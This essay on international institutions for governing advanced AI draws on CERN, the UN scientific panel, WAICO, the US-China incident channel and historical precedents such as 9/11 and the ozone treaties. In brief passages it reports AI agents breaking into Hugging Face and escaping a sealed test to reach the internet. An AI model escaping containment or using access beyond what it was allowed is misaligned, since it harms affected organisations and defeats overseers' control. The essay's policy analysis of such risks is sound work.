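In 1953, twelve European countries, including communist Yugoslavia, signed the convention that created CERN. They wanted physicists to stay in Europe, and none of them could easily afford the largest particle accelerators alone. Members contribute in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. The convention forbids military work and requires CERN to make its results available to everyone.

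CERN has no power over research outside its own site, but physicists cooperate because it has the accelerator they want to use. The arrangement has survived many political quarrels, though CERN ended its cooperation agreements with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

Shared computing power would attract members to an AI body in the same way, but it would cost far more. Belfield writes that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips, 5 gigawatts of electricity and a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. CERN spends a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, so at that rate it would need more than a century to cover the investment.

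CERN's openness would cause a worse problem. A laboratory that published the weights of a frontier model would give it to criminals and hostile armies as well as to its members. Belfield therefore proposes a joint project quite unlike CERN, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models at a few heavily guarded sites. He argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large technology companies or one state. China would probably see it as an attempt to win the AI race, although Belfield would seek agreements with adversaries in the project's last phase.

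The AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues is closer to the original CERN. It would bring researchers together to study how to control the most advanced models, not to build them. It could publish most of its findings, since everyone benefits from better ways to keep an AI agent inside its test environment. A computing budget of CERN's size could pay for useful work of this kind. The project would still depend on companies to let it study their latest models, and it might draw safety researchers away from those companies.

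### What exists for AI now

By December 2026 several international bodies for AI were at work, and none of them could inspect a laboratory or punish a country.

| Body | Members | What it can do | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Publish a yearly assessment | General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts, with advisers from more than 30 countries | Publish reports and updates | Second edition in February 2026 |
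| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries, later 38 signatories | Organise training, exchanges and joint projects | First summit in November 2026 |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | Exchange views and warnings | Leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 |

#### Two scientific assessments

A UN General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue among governments. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) counts the resolution as a step towards the UN-centred system that the paper's Chinese and foreign contributors favour. Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country. They assess published research and may not tell governments what to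 do. Military uses of AI are outside their mandate.

Governments do not approve the panel's findings line by line, which should make the panel quicker than the IPCC and harder to censor. It also means that no government has committed itself to the findings. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. The votes against came from Paraguay and the United States, the country with the most to tell the panel about frontier AI.

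The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel and has no formal link to the UN. Governments commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio leads it. Countries nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, and the team has published short updates between editions. That schedule is much closer to the pace AI requires. But its writers, like the UN panel, cannot make a company hand over unpublished test results.

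#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. It is an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders included ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* includes Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa, but not India, Japan or any member of the European Union. The number of signatories later rose to 38, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru. China proposed the organisation in 2025 and is its depositary, the government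 that keeps the treaty and records who has joined.

WAICO is mainly the kind of institution that spreads access. Klerk.ru describes its work as helping members exchange experience and technology, coordinate their national strategies and run joint research and education. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that at the launch President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years. None of this work involves checking what developers do.

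At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and called for affordable, non-discriminatory access to computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. The agreement sets no conditions on a member's political system, which makes the organisation easy to join and helps explain its rapid growth. But Iran's request shows how an institution that spreads access conflicts with one that sets safety rules, because most proposals for controlling AI would restrict the chips that Iran wants.

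António Guterres attended the launch and said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO includes China, one of the two leading AI countries, so its standards could matter a good deal if China applied them to its own companies. American membership seems unlikely. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join in November. But Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and his administration promotes a rival group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals among friendly countries.

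#### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for reporting incidents. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments issued nearly identical statements, but the White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue".

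In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China were still establishing a channel through which either could promptly warn the other about a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation to address AI's safety risks and keep AI always under human control. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without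 a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the Shenzhen talks included this agreement. The agreement Bessent described goes further than the understanding of November 2024, in which President Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons.

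The two countries are competing as hard as before. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese customers who rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. Rivalry need not prevent this kind of cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, because both feared an accidental war. The hotline did not limit either side's weapons, and each government could use it without trusting the other.

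A hotline helps only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could use that meeting to name the officials who must answer calls and to define which incidents they must report.

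A government also cannot pass on a warning it has not received. In July 2026 OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing during that week, however well the channel worked.

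## Does a disaster have to come first, and is there time?

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security after 9/11 and a board to inspect auditors after Enron collapsed. Plans for international control of nuclear energy multiplied after Hiroshima. If governments build strong institutions only after a catastrophe, an overseer for AI may come too late to prevent the worst accident.

### Institutions with and without a disaster

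Enron is the clearest case of a scandal leading to a law. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act less than eight months after the company went bankrupt. But Enron alone was not quite enough, and the bill was moving slowly in the Senate until June 2002, when the telephone company WorldCom admitted to hiding almost $4 billion in costs. The Senate passed the bill unanimously within three weeks of that admission.

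Hiroshima fits the pattern less well. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich calls it too simple to say that the shock convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments took more than a decade to create the first international nuclear authority, and several leading figures believed they could not stop the spread. She adds that Eisenhower's proposal for the IAEA was also an attempt to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks.

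Other institutions needed no disaster. Röhrlich points to the International Telegraph Union, which governments founded in Paris in 1865 because messages had to cross borders. Before then, clerks at some frontiers wrote out telegrams by hand and passed them across. Governments agreed the Chicago aviation convention in 1944 because they wanted airlines to fly abroad after the war and needed common rules, not because of an air crash. The war did help, since it had left the Allies with large fleets of transport aircraft and the habit of planning new institutions together. The UN bodies behind the IPCC began planning it in 1987, the year before a hot American summer made global warming front-page news.

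The ozone treaties are the most encouraging case, because governments acted on warnings, before any catastrophe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Governments signed a first, general convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The hole alarmed people, and in Montreal in September 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs, although researchers had not yet established what caused it.

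These cases show that a disaster doesn't always have to come first. But most of the institutions that began without one either helped their members do business, as the telegraph union did, or had no power over them, like the IPCC. The Montreal agreement did restrict a profitable product, but only a few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes.

The cases are weaker evidence on how much a disaster improves the odds, because a list of existing institutions leaves out the disasters after which nobody built one. At an April 2001 hearing, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Homeland Defense* (2002), Senator Jon Kyl mentioned the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the Oklahoma City bombing and the attacks on American embassies in Africa. None of them had led to a homeland security department. It is also easy to find some disaster in the ten years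 before almost any institution began.

### Why the opening after Hiroshima closed

A shock may still change what politicians are willing to discuss. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studied the years from 1944 to 1951 and concluded that proposals that normally look naive can become official policy, but the technology has to be spectacularly disruptive and people have to feel that international politics is in crisis.

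Both conditions held in late 1945. Many people had just lived through a terrible war and expected the next major one to wipe out whole cities. Governments were already founding the United Nations and a new system for the world economy. The atomic scientists had sudden prestige and used it to lobby for international control. In that setting a State Department committee could propose that an international authority own the world's uranium, which would have intruded on states far more than anything in the UN Charter.

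The opening lasted less than a year. Zaidi and Dafoe find that much of the support from powerful people was shallow. Some officials wanted the public to see them negotiating and expected to blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. The secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up the committee partly to keep Congress from controlling atomic diplomacy. Then the exposure of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 and quarrels over Iran and Turkey made cooperation look foolish. Meanwhile, the scientists put much of their effort into a domestic fight over whether soldiers or civilians should control American atomic energy. By mid-1946, when Bernard Baruch presented the American plan, his government was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

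The proposals also came late. The bomb was secret until August 1945, so few people could work on how to govern it, and those who could were busy with the war. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, described the problem to the president in April 1945, but little serious work followed. One of his early ideas was that the Soviet Union might liberalise its government in return for atomic information. The first detailed plan appeared seven months after Hiroshima, when relations with the Soviet Union were already worsening.

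Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better preparation would have saved the plan. Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed more of the Soviet Union than he could accept. Preparation helps most when politicians want to act but lack a design, and it cannot make a rival government want an agreement.

Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that AI may not cause anything as vivid as the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki before the important decisions have to be made. The break-ins of 2026 frightened specialists but hurt few people, and the main American response so far is an accord without penalties.

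### The Hart-Rudman Commission

The United States had a design for a homeland security agency seven months before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 1998 President Clinton and Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, agreed that national security needed a broad review. Two former senators, the Democrat Gary Hart and the Republican Warren Rudman, led a temporary commission of 14 members, which worked for two and a half years on a budget of $10 million. Its first report, in September 1999, predicted that "Americans will likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers", according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded*.

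The final report came out on 31 January 2001, eleven days after George W. Bush took office. It made 50 recommendations, including an independent National Homeland Security Agency. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal gave it almost no coverage. Hart and Rudman met Donald Rumsfeld, Colin Powell and Condoleezza Rice that spring but got no commitments, and Rudman later said that the report "went into a dustbin at the White House". Only two senators attended the hearing in April. Rudman told them that some experts thought the public would never understand the threat until an attack happened, which he called "a horrible thought".

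Congress soon returned to the commission's plan. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Responding to Homeland Threats* (2001), the record of a hearing held ten days after the attacks, reprints the commission's final report. On 11 October, Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill to create a department. Representative Mac Thornberry had proposed the commission's agency in a bill before 9/11, and in May 2002 he sponsored the House version of a later Lieberman bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HSA@20 Episode Companion* (2023).

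The table compares the plan, as Hart and Rudman's commission and Thornberry's first bill set it out, with what Congress enacted.

| Element | Plan of early 2001 | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Independent agency whose head would have Cabinet status | Cabinet department |
| Emergencies | FEMA as the foundation | FEMA as one part among many |
| Borders | Customs Service, Border Patrol, Coast Guard | All three, and the rest of the immigration service |
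| Infrastructure | Small offices from the Commerce Department and the FBI | Took in most of them |
| Other agencies | None | Secret Service, Transportation Security Administration and others |
| Oversight | One homeland security committee in each house | Named such committees but left many others with authority |

Congress therefore adopted most of the plan for the executive branch and greatly enlarged it, but did much less about the part that affected its own members. The Annenberg Center reports that by 2011–2013 more than 100 committees and subcommittees claimed authority over the department.

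The ready-made design saved drafting time. The House received the administration's bill on 24 June 2002 and voted on it on 26 July. The design did not shorten the political dispute, because Bush opposed a department for most of the first nine months after the attacks.

A plan written in advance can also address the wrong failure. The commission's agency would have guarded borders and responded to attacks, but it would probably not have made the CIA and the FBI share what they knew. Rudman himself thought that adopting all his recommendations at once "probably wouldn't have made a difference" on 11 September. Several AI bills now before Congress could serve the same purpose after a serious accident as Thornberry's bill did. Their sponsors would do well to state which failure each bill is meant to prevent, so that Congress can compare it with the one that occurs.

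### How long institutions take, and how fast AI changes

METR, one of the organisations that examined the Hugging Face break-in, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress. It gives AI models tasks that people have also done and rates each task by how long people needed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the original chart the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months. The increase over any period is then:

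Increase = 2^(months ÷ 4)

For the 14 months from 9/11 to the Homeland Security Act, this gives 3.5 doublings, or roughly an elevenfold increase. The table shows the same calculation for other institutions, counting only full months.

| From | To | Months | Doublings | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 2002 | 7 | 1.75 | 3-fold |
| 9/11, September 2001 | Homeland Security Act, November 2002 | 14 | 3.5 | 11-fold |
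| Chicago convention signed, December 1944 | Convention in force, April 1947 | 27 | 6.75 | 110-fold |
| Atoms for Peace speech, December 1953 | IAEA Statute in force, July 1957 | 43 | 10.75 | 1,700-fold |
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | NPT in force, March 1970 | 294 | 73.5 | Too large to mean anything |

The starting points involve some choice. Counted from Hart and Rudman's proposal instead of the attacks, the Homeland Security Act took 21 months.

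The last two columns are an illustration, not a forecast. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. An elevenfold increase would bring them to eleven-week tasks by the time Congress had passed a comparable law. The increase in the IAEA row would bring them to tasks of 1,700 weeks, most of a working life, and nobody has a way to test that. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Faisal, citing The Information, gives 3.6 months as the latest figure, which would make the increase over 14 months about fifteenfold. If progress slowed to one doubling every seven months, the increase would be fourfold.

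METR's own researchers are cautious about the measure. Their November update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). For the longest tasks, METR has to estimate how long people would take. Most of its tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports.

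The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than the chart implies. He also finds that, from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's models complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. His evidence includes little or nothing from Anthropic, which has published less detail.

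METR did examine Anthropic from the inside, between August and October 2026. It concluded, however, that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, assuming a constant doubling time could underestimate future progress. But METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

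Even a perfect measure of task length would not measure danger, because a model that works eleven times longer without help is not eleven times more likely to break out of a test. But the comparison suggests that if a legislature starts drafting after an accident, it will probably be writing rules for models quite different from the ones that caused it.

### Act early, or wait until the technology settles?

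In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to AI. While a technology is young, governments can still change its course but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that change is expensive.

One response is to act before the evidence is complete, as governments did on ozone. Easterly's reading of the missed warnings of 2001 leads to the same conclusion. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also argue for acting early, because some defences take much longer to build than others. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model, companies such as Mozilla could use a private version to find and repair flaws in their software, and a few weeks' notice may have been enough. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer. Exporting chips and publishing a model's weights are also hard to undo.

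The opposite response is to avoid permanent institutions while the technology is still changing. The American plan of 1946 supports this view. Its drafters hoped that adding another isotope to uranium or plutonium would leave it usable in power stations but very hard to turn into a bomb. Other scientists soon doubted the idea, and it did not work out. If governments had created the authority the plan proposed, it might have spent years handing out fuel it wrongly believed was safe. The drafters did recognise that the line between safe and dangerous activities would need constant review. A legal threshold for training compute could go out of date in the same way.

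Institutions can also become hard to correct. The Homeland Security Act let the department's secretary rearrange much of its internal structure, and secretaries used this power nine times. In 2007 Congress blocked its use through a spending law, and by 2023 had repeated the ban almost every year, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The ozone agreement avoided much of this trouble because it made revision routine. Its members must review the limits at least every four years, and can tighten those on chemicals already covered without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 they replaced the plan to halve CFC use with one to end it by 2000. This worked partly because new evidence kept supporting tighter limits. Evidence about AI may well be more mixed, so AI rules would have to be as easy to loosen as to tighten.

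### Laws and bodies with an end date

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. In 1978, after the Watergate scandal, Congress created a system under which judges appointed independent prosecutors to investigate senior officials, but it authorised the system for only five years at a time. Congress renewed it more than once, let it lapse in 1992, revived it in 1994 and let it expire for good in 1999. By then Republicans resented the Iran-Contra investigation and Democrats resented the one that led to Clinton's impeachment.

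Most of the expiring powers in the PATRIOT Act, by contrast, became permanent. A likely reason for the difference is that the prosecutors investigated politicians, who noticed the burden and could vote in Congress. Under an AI law, companies would feel the burden and lobby hard at every renewal, while the people the law protected might not know it was about to expire. A sunset clause would therefore work better if an independent body had to publish an assessment before each vote.

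The Homeland Security Act gave the president up to a year to adjust the new department's structure. Bush submitted his plan on the day he signed the Act and modified it in January 2003, before most of the agencies had moved. Hurricane Katrina exposed weaknesses in the department more than two years later.

A temporary body suits work that has a natural end. In 1989, after hundreds of American savings banks failed, Congress set up the Resolution Trust Corporation to close them and sell their assets. It dealt with 747 institutions and shut down at the end of 1995, a year earlier than first planned. Investigating an AI accident or registering the chips that companies already own also has a natural end, but supervising new models does not. Temporary bodies also leave nobody behind to press for their recommendations, as Hart and Rudman discovered when Clinton and Gingrich had both left office.

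### Powers that wait for a trigger

Another option is to agree on a power now and use it only if a defined event occurs. American stock exchanges have automatic "circuit breakers", which regulators approved after the crash of October 1987. Under the present rules, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 before late afternoon stops all trading for 15 minutes, and a 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day. The rule stopped the market four times in March 2020. No official had to decide during a panic whether the fall was serious enough, and the mildest measure delayed trading only briefly.

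Triggers are harder to apply when the event is open to interpretation. The UN resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed any party to the agreement to report a serious violation. Earlier UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Iran's supporters could not use a veto to block the sanctions. The United States tried to use this procedure in 2020, but most of the Council said it had lost the right to do so by leaving the agreement. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, less than two months before it was due to expire. Russia and China refused to recognise the result.

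AI companies already have triggers in their own safety policies, and people disagree about them. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report, Anthropic had apparently crossed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones). The report's estimate of the acceleration runs from 1.3 to 3 times, so a company and its critics can both find support in it.

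A government would do better to choose an event that engineers can observe directly, such as an AI agent reaching the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed. OpenAI's agents did this in May 2026.
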